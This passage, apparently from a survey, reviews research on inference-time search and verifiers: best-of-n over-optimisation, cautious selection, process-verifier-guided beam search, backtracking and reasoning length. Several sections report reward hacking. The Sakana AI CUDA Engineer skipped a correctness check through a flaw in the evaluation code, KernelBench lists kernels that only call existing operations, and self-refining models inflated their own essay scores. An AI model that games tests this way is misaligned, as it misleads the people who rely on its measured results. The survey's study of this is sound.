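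The regret is the average true reward of $\pi^*$ minus the average true reward of the answers that the search returns. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n has a regret of at most roughly

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon^2)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

once the number of samples $N$ is larger than about $C \log(1/\varepsilon^2)$. "Roughly" means up to a constant factor.

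The first term is the shortfall from drawing too few samples. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as one from $\pi^*$.

The second term is the loss caused by scoring errors. Best-of-n makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely, so the scorer's mean squared error on the returned answers is at most $N$ times its mean squared error on ordinary answers. The average error on the returned answers is therefore at most the square root of this bound.

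The table works through an example with $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, setting the constants and the logarithm to 1.

| Samples | Too few samples: $10/N$ | Scoring errors: $0.01\sqrt{N}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is lowest near 159 samples. At 10 or 10,000 samples it is at least 1, which guarantees nothing because rewards only run from 0 to 1. These figures leave out the logarithm, which is about 9.2. Including it moves the minimum to about 700 samples, where the regret bound is 0.40.

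The bound describes the worst case. A mean squared error of 0.0001 could mean that the scorer is off by 0.01 on every answer. Best-of-n would then do little harm at any $N$, because the answer it returns could be at most 0.02 worse than the best in the pool. But the same error could also come from a scorer that is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. A pool of 10,000 samples has a 63 percent chance of including such an answer. An average error measured on ordinary answers can't distinguish these two scorers.

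Huang and colleagues also prove that, for large $N$, the regret of best-of-n grows with $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ in some cases, apart from logarithmic factors, so the second term isn't just a weakness of their analysis. As a result, even with the ideal number of samples, the regret may shrink only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ as the scorer improves.

Other selection methods can do better, but only up to a point. For any algorithm that relies on the same samples and scores, and any achievable coverage coefficient of at least 16, there is a case in which the regret is at least

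$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, the limit is 0.01 for $C = 16$ and 0.025 for $C = 100$. The same scores are compatible with several true rewards, and more sampling cannot show which is the real one. Lowering the limit requires a better scorer or a model that gives good answers more often.

### Selecting more cautiously

Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm, called inference-time pessimism, that matches this lower limit up to a constant factor. It favours answers with high scores but restricts how much more likely any single answer can become. The setting $\beta$ controls how strong this restriction is.

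The algorithm first draws $N$ answers and scores them. It then finds a cut-off $\lambda$ and gives each answer the weight

$$w = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat{r} - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

choosing $\lambda$ so that the average weight is 1. Answers that score below the cut-off get no weight. Finally, it goes through sampled answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first answer accepted. If it accepts none, it returns an ordinary extra sample.

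Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.3. The cut-off is then 0.4, and the weights are 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2. The cautious algorithm always accepts an answer that scores 1.0, accepts one that scores 0.8 two times in three, and accepts one that scores 0.6 one time in three. Given enough samples, it returns these three kinds 50, 33 and 17 percent of the time, respectively. If the score of 1.0 is a mistake, best-of-n would almost always return the wrongly scored answer, while the cautious algorithm would return it only half the time.

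With best-of-n, increasing $N$ does two things at once. It enlarges the pool and also lets the search move further towards the extreme scores. Pessimism separates the two. No answer can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely, however many samples the algorithm draws. Its regret is at most roughly

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

With $C = 10$, $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and the best value of $\beta$, each term is about 0.03. The total of 0.09 is half the minimum for best-of-n in the table, though both figures ignore constants. The guarantee also still holds as $N$ increases. But the best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers rarely know, so they usually have to tune $\beta$.

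Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the model and four reward models as scorers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and pessimism used up to 8,192 with its best $\beta$.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
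| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-n did worse than no search at all. Pessimism prevented the loss, but its gain of 0.9 was within the margin of error. With the two strongest scorers, pessimism brought no benefit. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned its parameter $\beta$ but fixed best-of-n at a very large number of samples.

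Huang and colleagues explain the small differences with their theory, which predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong, as on GSM8K. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage when quality comes in degrees, for instance when a grader marks the whole proof as well as the final answer.

### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. The new analysis measures success by win rate, which is how often the selected answer has higher true quality than an ordinary answer, with a tie counting as half a win. It measures the scorer's error by the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the chance that the scorer and the true reward rank two ordinary answers differently,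 again with an adjustment for ties.

Sriraman and Block argue that these measures fit the way developers build and use reward models. People usually compare two answers instead of scoring each one, so the data show which answer is better but not by how much. Doubling a reward model's scores would change its squared error but not the answer best-of-n returns.

Their bound again has one term that rises with the number of samples $N$ and one that falls. The rising term is about $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The falling term measures the probability that the better policy puts on answers the model gives too rarely for $N$ samples to reach. They prove that, in the worst case, no other algorithm can beat well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor.

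The two papers are compatible because they set different goals and make different assumptions about the scorer. Suppose the best 0.1 percent of answers have a reward of 1, and the next best have a reward of 0.1. A search that returns an answer just below the top 0.1 percent loses nine-tenths of the possible reward. But that answer beats nearly 99.9 percent of ordinary answers, so the search loses almost nothing in win rate. Huang and colleagues' examples of suboptimal best-of-n depend on such rare, high-reward answers. When every answer is either right or wrong, reward and win rate agree, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

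The choice between win rate and average reward matters for undesirable behaviour because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one the same if both lose the comparison. Average reward can reflect how much worse the dangerous answer is, if someone can put a meaningful number on the harm.

Sriraman and Block also confirm that best-of-n over-optimises under their measure when $N$ is too large. Their remedy is to pick at random from the top-scoring fraction $1/M$ of the samples instead of taking the top one. In the earlier example, where the top-scoring 5 percent of answers were worthless, picking at random from the top quarter gives an average quality of about 0.68 for any large number of samples, compared with best-of-n's peak of 0.62. But picking from the top twentieth would return only worthless answers, so the method still depends on choosing a suitable fraction.

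### Finding the stopping point

Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method for choosing the number of samples. It needs a set of answers with both the scorer's scores and true quality ratings, which might come from a stronger but more expensive judge. HedgeTune converts each score $\hat{r}$ into a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns an answer at percentile $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, so the ratings are enough to calculate the average true quality for every n without running any new searches. HedgeTune finds the point where this average stops rising by solving

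$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

where $r^*(u)$ is the true quality at percentile $u$. For the example with the worthless top 5 percent, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to 4.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune with a small Pythia model, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They trained the reward models on preferences from a larger reward model, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. When quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, HedgeTune found a setting close to the peak. When the scorer's ratings conflicted with true quality throughout, it was best not to select at all.

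The method relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one peak or trough as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition, such as that quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose answers are good only if their scores fall between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent. The chance of returning a good answer is then 20 percent with one sample, 30 percent with three, 3 percent with twenty and 63 percent with a thousand. A method that stops at the first peak would miss the second rise.

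HedgeTune chooses one setting for a whole set of prompts, while *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection for each prompt based on how the scores are distributed. The paper scales scores from 0 to 1 and models the chance that a score lies within $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$. Under this model, only one answer in 10 billion scores above 0.9 when $\kappa$ is 0.1, compared with 63 percent of answers when $\kappa$ is 5.

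Hsu and colleagues show that caution is better when there are many high scores, which they call a heavy tail, because strong selection is then more likely to pick answers with mistakenly high scores. When high scores are very rare, they favour aggressive selection, since a cautious method would seldom return the few outstanding answers. Best-of-Tails estimates $\kappa$ from the top scores in each pool. It then sets its selection rule between the weights used in inference-time pessimism and a soft version of best-of-n, in which an answer's weight rises exponentially with its score.

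Hsu and colleagues compared best-of-n, pessimism and Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 samples per prompt. Best-of-n eventually over-optimised and its true quality declined, while pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true quality than pessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of $\kappa$ is unreliable with fewer than 50 samples and that scores clustered in several groups can distort it.

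Unlike HedgeTune, Best-of-Tails doesn't need true ratings to set $\kappa$ for a prompt. But because it sets $\kappa$ from the scores alone, it would treat two prompts with identical scores in the same way, even if the top-scoring answers were excellent for one and worthless for the other.

### When wrong answers pass the test

Some verifiers only accept or reject answers, rather than ranking them. With unit tests, for example, a system can keep generating programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this method is also limited, because wrong programs can pass the tests.

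Suppose that 10 percent of a model's programs for a task are correct and pass the tests, 5 percent are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. The first program to pass then has a two in three chance of being correct. Generating more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't change that chance.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with limited tests. They used the much more thorough tests of HumanEval+ to check which passing programs were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the HumanEval tests. Some were so unreliable that, even with unlimited attempts, they couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

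The best number of attempts also depends on how bad a mistake is. If a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one is worth $-c$ and returning nothing is worth 0, then a passing program is worth using only if its chance of being correct exceeds $c/(1 + c)$. When $c$ is 4, that is 80 percent. Tasks tend to be harder when the first few attempts all fail, and a program that passes later is more likely to be wrong. For realistic values of $c$, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was often fewer than 10 attempts, even if computation was free, and that for some weak models it was zero.

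Later work by Huang and colleagues and by Sriraman and Block has shown that a cautious method can keep using more samples without its guarantee getting worse. But none of these methods removes the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found. If a wrong program and a correct one both pass every test, a selection method cannot use the test results to identify the correct one.

An automated search can also exploit a fault in the software that runs the tests. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its "AI CUDA Engineer", which combined language models with an evolutionary search to write faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Outside analysts couldn't reproduce the gains. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports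 that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it skip the check for correct output. Sakana AI confirmed the exploit in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

The search had selected for measured speed, and a kernel that avoids the correctness check can score well without doing the required work. An evolutionary search can make this problem worse than best-of-n would, because it builds new candidates from earlier high-scoring ones and can spread any exploit it finds.

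Other exploits are simpler. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab to a benchmark for AI-written kernels, lists programs that call existing high-level operations instead of containing a new kernel. The lab has since made its tests more robust. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares results from thousands of runs on tests that an agent can use and on separate tasks that it can't see. Hidden tests can reveal an exploit that the visible ones reward, but they are in effect no longer hidden once the search uses their results to select programs.

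### What an exact checker leaves open

A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so the bound's term for scoring errors disappears. The remaining limit is the difficulty of finding a valid proof, and extra samples can only help. Stroebl and colleagues note that if a checker sometimes rejects a valid proof, for example by running out of time, this usually does little harm because the system can generate another.

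The formal statement can still be the wrong one. Suppose someone wants to prove that a payment program never lets an account go into debt, and defines the balance as deposits minus withdrawals, using Lean's natural numbers. These start at 0, and any subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement that the balance is never negative is then true of every program, including one that allows unlimited withdrawals. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of that statement, but the proof wouldn't show that the program prevents debt.

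*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, describes the same condition. A formal check can give a strong guarantee only if the written criterion and its assumptions accurately represent the task. More samples can't reveal a mismatch, since every proof the checker accepts is valid for the statement as written. Someone has to compare the statement with the original question, ideally before the search begins. This comparison matters more if the same model writes both the statement and the proof, because a search that rewards only accepted proofs will favour statements that are easy to prove.

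## Guiding an answer while it is being written

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, which wastes work when success needs many correct steps in a row. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only about one attempt in a million is entirely correct. If a process verifier could detect each wrong step as it was written, the model could redo that step immediately. Each step would take two tries on average, so the whole proof would take about 40 tries at single steps.

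*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) describes this difference in terms of coverage. When only finished answers are judged, the computation needed depends on how rare a good complete answer is, and that rarity can grow exponentially with length. With step-by-step guidance, it depends on how rare a good next step is, multiplied by the number of steps.

### The ideal process verifier

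An ideal process verifier gives the probability that the model will reach an acceptable answer if it continues from the text so far. Researchers call this the value function:

$$V(x, y_{1:h}) = \Pr(\text{finished answer is acceptable} \mid x, y_{1:h})$$

Here $y_{1:h}$ is the first $h$ tokens of the answer. To guide generation, the system multiplies each next token's probability by the value of the text that would result, then rescales the products to add up to 1:

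$$\pi^*(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) \propto \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\, V(x, y_{1:h})$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and lead to an acceptable answer 10, 40 and 90 percent of the time. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09, which rescale to 22, 44 and 33 percent. If the system reweights every token this way, it produces acceptable answers in the same proportions as sampling from the model normally and discarding the unacceptable ones.

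This kind of guidance finds rare answers sooner, but it can't produce an answer that the policy gives zero probability. The verifier also has to contain the information that separates good continuations from bad ones. For instance, it could steer a model to Adam Kalai's birthday only if it already contained the date.

Developers usually have to learn an approximate value function. They let the model complete each partial answer several times and train a verifier to predict the success rate. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, chose this approach after trying a verifier trained on human labels for individual steps. Even best-of-n easily exploited that verifier's errors, probably because the labels were for GPT-4's solutions and the experiments used PaLM 2. Value also depends on the policy, so a correct first step has a low value if the model can't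 carry out the rest of the solution.

### Token sampling, beam search and tree search

Reward-augmented decoding applies the multiplication rule to single tokens. Adding the logarithm of the value to a token's logit has the same effect as multiplying its probability by the value. At each position, the system keeps the token it samples and permanently discards the alternatives. It calls the verifier once for every candidate token, so a 500-token answer with 20 candidates per position takes 10,000 calls.

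Beam search usually works with larger steps, such as one line of a calculation, and so needs fewer calls. In Snell and colleagues' version with a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model first writes 16 opening steps. The search keeps the four that the verifier scores highest and permanently discards the other 12. The model then writes four continuations of each remaining candidate, making 16 again. This repeats until the answers are finished or the search reaches 40 rounds, and a weighted vote chooses among the final answers. A variant called lookahead search extends each candidate by up to k more steps before scoring it, which takes about k + 1 times as much computation.

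Monte Carlo tree search keeps the partial answers it has explored and can return to them. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe four phases:

1. Starting from the prompt, the search follows branches with high average scores, but sometimes tries less explored ones.
2. At the edge of the explored tree, the model proposes new next steps.
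3. The model continues from a new step to a finished answer.
4. The verifier scores that answer, and the search updates the average score of every partial answer along the path.

The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. This version calls the verifier only on finished answers and uses their scores to decide which partial answers to develop further.

### How small errors accumulate

If a verifier overestimates by 1 percent at each of 500 steps, the errors compound to a factor of $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. This matters only if the verifier overrates some candidate tokens more than others, because an equal error across all candidates cancels when the system rescales the probabilities.

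Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, where any answer without a c is acceptable. Suppose the verifier is exact, except that it overrates every text ending in a by 1 percent. An answer of 500 a's should be as likely as one of 500 b's, but it becomes 145 times as likely. Most answers mix the two letters, so the distortion is usually much smaller, and the average number of a's rises only from 250 to 251. With a 10 percent error, it rises to 262, a shift of more than one standard deviation. In this example, the distance between the intended and actual distributions grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the answer's length, until the two are far apart.

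A verifier may also detect a bad token only after the model has written the next one. It then gives all the current candidates the same score, so guided sampling does no better than the original policy. The score shows that the previous token was a mistake, but a method that only moves forward can't correct it.

Beam search adds the winner's curse to every round, because it keeps the candidates with the highest scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a round with $n$ candidates, only one of them correct. The correct one is better by $\Delta$, and the scoring errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best-scoring wrong candidate is then overrated by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, which suggests a limit on the useful number of candidates:

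$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is below 3 if $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, and about 91 if $\Delta$ is three times $\sigma$. This estimate is conservative because beam search keeps several candidates, and more than one may be correct.

Dalal and colleagues tested two kinds of score for guiding beam search on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With a trained process verifier, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model itself, one model's accuracy stayed flat and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points. They didn't test wider beams, so the experiment doesn't show at what width the process verifier would stop helping.

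Beam search can't recover once it drops its last workable partial answer. If it has a 98 percent chance of keeping at least one at each step, it has only a 55 percent chance of still having one after 30 steps. Adding candidates doesn't always solve this. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows that a larger pool is more likely to contain a workable step, but also more likely to contain an unworkable one with a mistakenly high score.

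### Going back: the VGB algorithm

Rohatgi and colleagues designed VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, to limit this accumulation of errors. From the current text, VGB can either add a token or delete the last one. It gives each move a weight and chooses at random in proportion to the weights:

- Adding a token has a weight equal to the token's probability under the model times the verifier's score for the longer text.
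- Deleting the last token has a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current text.

Suppose the current text has a score of 0.6, but its possible continuations average only 0.2 when weighted by their probabilities. VGB deletes the last token with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent. With an exact verifier, the continuations would also average 0.6, and VGB would be equally likely to move forwards or backwards. (The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.)

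Under this rule, scoring errors on partial answers affect how long VGB takes to reach the final distribution, but not the distribution itself. An inflated score makes VGB more likely to enter a partial answer, but also more likely to back out of it, by the same factor. If VGB runs for long enough, it reaches finished answers in proportion to their probability under the model times their final score.

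The main guarantee holds when finished answers can be checked exactly and the verifier's score for every partial answer is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the true value. For an answer of $H$ tokens, a run of about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, then brings the distribution of finished answers as close to the target as desired. A run may end on an unfinished text, so the algorithm may need about $H$ runs, or on the order of $H^3$ moves in total. A modification reduces the total to the order of $H^2$. For 500 tokens, that is on the order of 250,000 moves, compared with 500 for ordinary generation. This is still far less computation than best-of-n needs when good answers are exponentially rare.

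The assumption about the verifier is strict. A partial answer with no chance of success must score exactly zero, since no positive score is within a fixed factor of zero. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second result that requires the verifier to be accurate only on average over the partial versions of good answers, and doesn't require an exact final check. The computation required rises to order $H^5$, and the guarantee is weaker. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of the target answers, VGB makes the answer at most $48H(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$ times less likely than it should be. With 500 tokens, $\delta = 0.1$ and no verifier error, that is a factor of 240,000. The result rules out exponential losses but doesn't usefully predict performance.

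The experiments used small models and mostly short texts. In one, a model had to complete strings of balanced brackets after an opening unlike most of its training data. None of the other block-by-block sampling methods tested beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. In another, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e". A standard method blocks each token that contains an "e", which can lead the model into awkward sentences. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than that method's across a broad range of settings. These gains mostly required extra computation. The tested version of VGB stopped at the first finished answer, a shortcut that the proofs don't cover.

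Later work extends the idea to other kinds of generation. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in missing tokens in any order, using remasking to correct mistakes. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to diffusion models for continuous data, where verifier errors again affect the speed but not the target. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a more general random process that can rewind to earlier states.

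VGB makes its moves one after another, so it is slow even on parallel hardware. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a parallel alternative called particle filtering, which extends many partial answers together and, after each step, randomly copies or drops them according to how much their scores have changed. This cuts the waiting time to order $H$, but the number of partial answers must grow with length. Golowich and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable for any method of this type that chooses which partial answers to keep without using later scores, even if the verifier is always within a constant factor of the truth.

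### Guided search compared with best-of-n

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on competition mathematics, with budgets of up to 256 answers. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. The result also depended on difficulty, which they measured by how often the model solved each question in 2,048 attempts. On easy questions, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while on moderately hard ones it consistently beat best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions, which is consistent with the model almost never producing the necessary steps.

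Some of the beam search answers showed signs of over-optimisation, such as repetitive steps with little content, or solutions of only one or two steps. Choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-n while using a quarter of the computation, but that figure excludes the considerable computation needed to estimate difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise found that the best method depends on the policy, the process verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

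Cinquin and colleagues found no significant advantage for guided search across 23 mathematics benchmarks. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7 percent, beam search up to 71.9 and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2, although the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 79.8 percent of questions, so the verifier sometimes failed to select a correct answer that the policy had produced. The verifier's scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

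Joo and Klabjan published a newer comparison in August 2026 that also tested a more cautious beam search called maximin. Maximin avoids keeping partial answers that closely resemble one another, since the verifier may overrate them all for the same reason. The table gives accuracy in percent with a budget of 64 answers in progress at once. AIME is a US high-school mathematics competition.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
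|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, best-of-n | 88.4 | 76.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, beam search | 87.5 | 76.6 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maximin | 89.3 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, best-of-n | 89.6 | 65.8 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, beam search | 91.4 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maximin | 91.2 | 70.2 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Ordinary beam search matched best-of-n or did slightly worse for Qwen, and did better for Phi. With a budget of 16, it beat best-of-n in only one of eight comparisons, by 0.1 points, so the advantage at small budgets that Snell and colleagues found doesn't hold generally. Maximin was usually best, but each AIME set has only 30 questions, and the differences on those sets are about one question.

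Other ways of using a process verifier have done better. Golowich and colleagues compared particle filtering, using 32 partial answers, with best-of-32 by running each method a hundred times on every MATH-500 problem. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. Making the verifier's scores more extreme often improved accuracy, even though it moved them further from the ideal values. Golowich and colleagues suspect that extreme scores remove wrong partial answers more effectively, which matters more for finding one correct answer than for reproducing the full range of correct answers.

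Returning to earlier branches can also help. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) reports 66.2 percent accuracy for a budget-aware Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 tokens, compared with 32.8 percent for beam search. At 30,000 tokens the gap narrowed to 71.1 percent against 59.7 percent. The beam search figures come from a single run. The policy had 7 billion parameters, and Cinquin and colleagues, Joo and Klabjan, and Golowich and colleagues used policies that were no larger, so these results don't settle which method is best for the largest current models.

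### Revising against a judge

In self-refinement, a model writes a whole draft, a judge comments on it and scores it, and the model uses this feedback to write a new draft. The feedback changes the prompt, so a later draft can contain something that was very unlikely in the first. But the revisions follow the judge's preferences even when they are mistaken.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays. The same model revised and scored each essay over five rounds, and three people graded each essay by the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the final round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of scores. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

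The gap was statistically significant only when author and judge had access to the same number of earlier drafts. A separate GPT-3.5 judge that received each essay without its history gave scores close to the human ones. A fresh judge that takes no part in the revisions may therefore be a practical way to check the drafts.

Revision can also make a correct answer wrong. When Snell and colleagues trained PaLM 2 to revise its solutions to math problems, the next revision turned about 38 percent of correct answers into incorrect ones. They therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the drafts instead of returning the last one.

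More recent results are more favourable to revision. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of model judges on open-ended tasks, found that judge-guided revision improved responses in every setting it tested. Beam search with a judge was less dependable. It improved with larger budgets, but on one set of science questions it made Llama-3.1-8B perform worse than it did without guidance, particularly when the budget was small.

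## How longer reasoning differs from drawing more samples

Best-of-n draws every answer from the same distribution, so the thousandth sample is no more likely to be right than the first. Longer reasoning can change those odds, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If the model writes a chain of reasoning $r$ before its final answer $a$, the probability of that answer is

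$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

where the sum covers every chain the model might write. The weights stay fixed, but longer or better chains can make the right answer far more likely.

Suppose the answer to a calculation is a four-digit number, and a model that answers immediately gets it right once in 10,000 attempts. If the model writes out four steps and gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it reaches the correct answer in 81 percent of attempts. With immediate answers, it would take about 17,000 samples to have an 81 percent chance that at least one was correct, and the system would still need a checker to find it. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday, although it sometimes helps the model recall a fact it did learn.

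*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once parallel sampling has solved the problems a model already tends to get right, further progress depends on putting more computation into individual answers.

The same dependence on earlier text also carries mistakes forward. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a single chain has no competing branches, so the model can recover from an early misconception only by revising that chain. If a model misreads a question in 30 percent of its chains and never notices, longer reasoning can't raise its accuracy above 70 percent. A majority vote over 16 separate chains would be right about 95 percent of the time if the other 70 percent of chains are correct. But if the question's wording misleads most chains in the same way, the majority vote will be wrong too.

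### Controlling the length

Besides effort settings, developers can control the length of reasoning with a token budget, but both controls can be imprecise. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked nine models for different amounts of reasoning and found only a modest correlation between the amount requested and the amount written.

Budget forcing, a method from *s1* (2025), controls the length of a model's reasoning by intervening in the text. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, the software enforces a maximum by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then gives its best answer so far. To enforce a minimum, the software blocks that marker and can add the word "Wait", which encourages the model to reconsider its reasoning.

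With this method, the *s1* model answered 57 percent of the AIME 2024 questions correctly using 7,320 tokens of reasoning. Every method in the comparison eventually levelled off in accuracy, became hard to control or ran out of room in the context window, the maximum length of text the model can process.

Forcing a model to reason for too long can also reduce its accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) set a minimum number of reasoning tokens on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, and found that accuracy declined when the minimum became too high. Using several parallel chains worked better. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall in accuracy, with repetitive text at long lengths.

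### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Turning reasoning on and lengthening it are different changes. Comparing no reasoning with 1,024 tokens tests the effect of turning it on, while comparing 1,024 tokens with 16,384 tests the effect of lengthening it. Gema and colleagues could test both effects on the Claude and open models, but only the effect of lengthening on OpenAI's o-series, where users can't turn reasoning off.

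The nine models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In one set of tests, the prompt set a reasoning budget and instructed the model to use all of it. In another, the model chose its own length, and the researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer.

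They built tasks to expose possible weaknesses:

- **Counting with distractions.** A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probability statements or Python code, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2.
- **Predicting grades.** The model estimated a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress.
- **Logic puzzles.** The model used a list of clues to work out which properties belonged to which person or position.

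| Task | When told to reason for longer | In attempts that were naturally longer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with mathematical distractions | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 stayed nearly perfect | Opus 4 fell similarly; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting with Python distractions | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved | Opus 4 fell by less; R1 changed little |
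| Predicting grades without examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini did worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Mostly flat or noisy; Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini did worse |
| Logic puzzles | The Claude models and o3-mini tended to improve; the others were noisy | All nine models did worse |

On the counting questions, the models often reached a simpler interpretation in their written reasoning and then returned to the distractions. In the grades task, hours of study had the strongest correlation with the true grade, at 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Including examples of other students and their grades in the prompt corrected this for every model except o3-mini, so the failure depended on the prompt as well as the weights.

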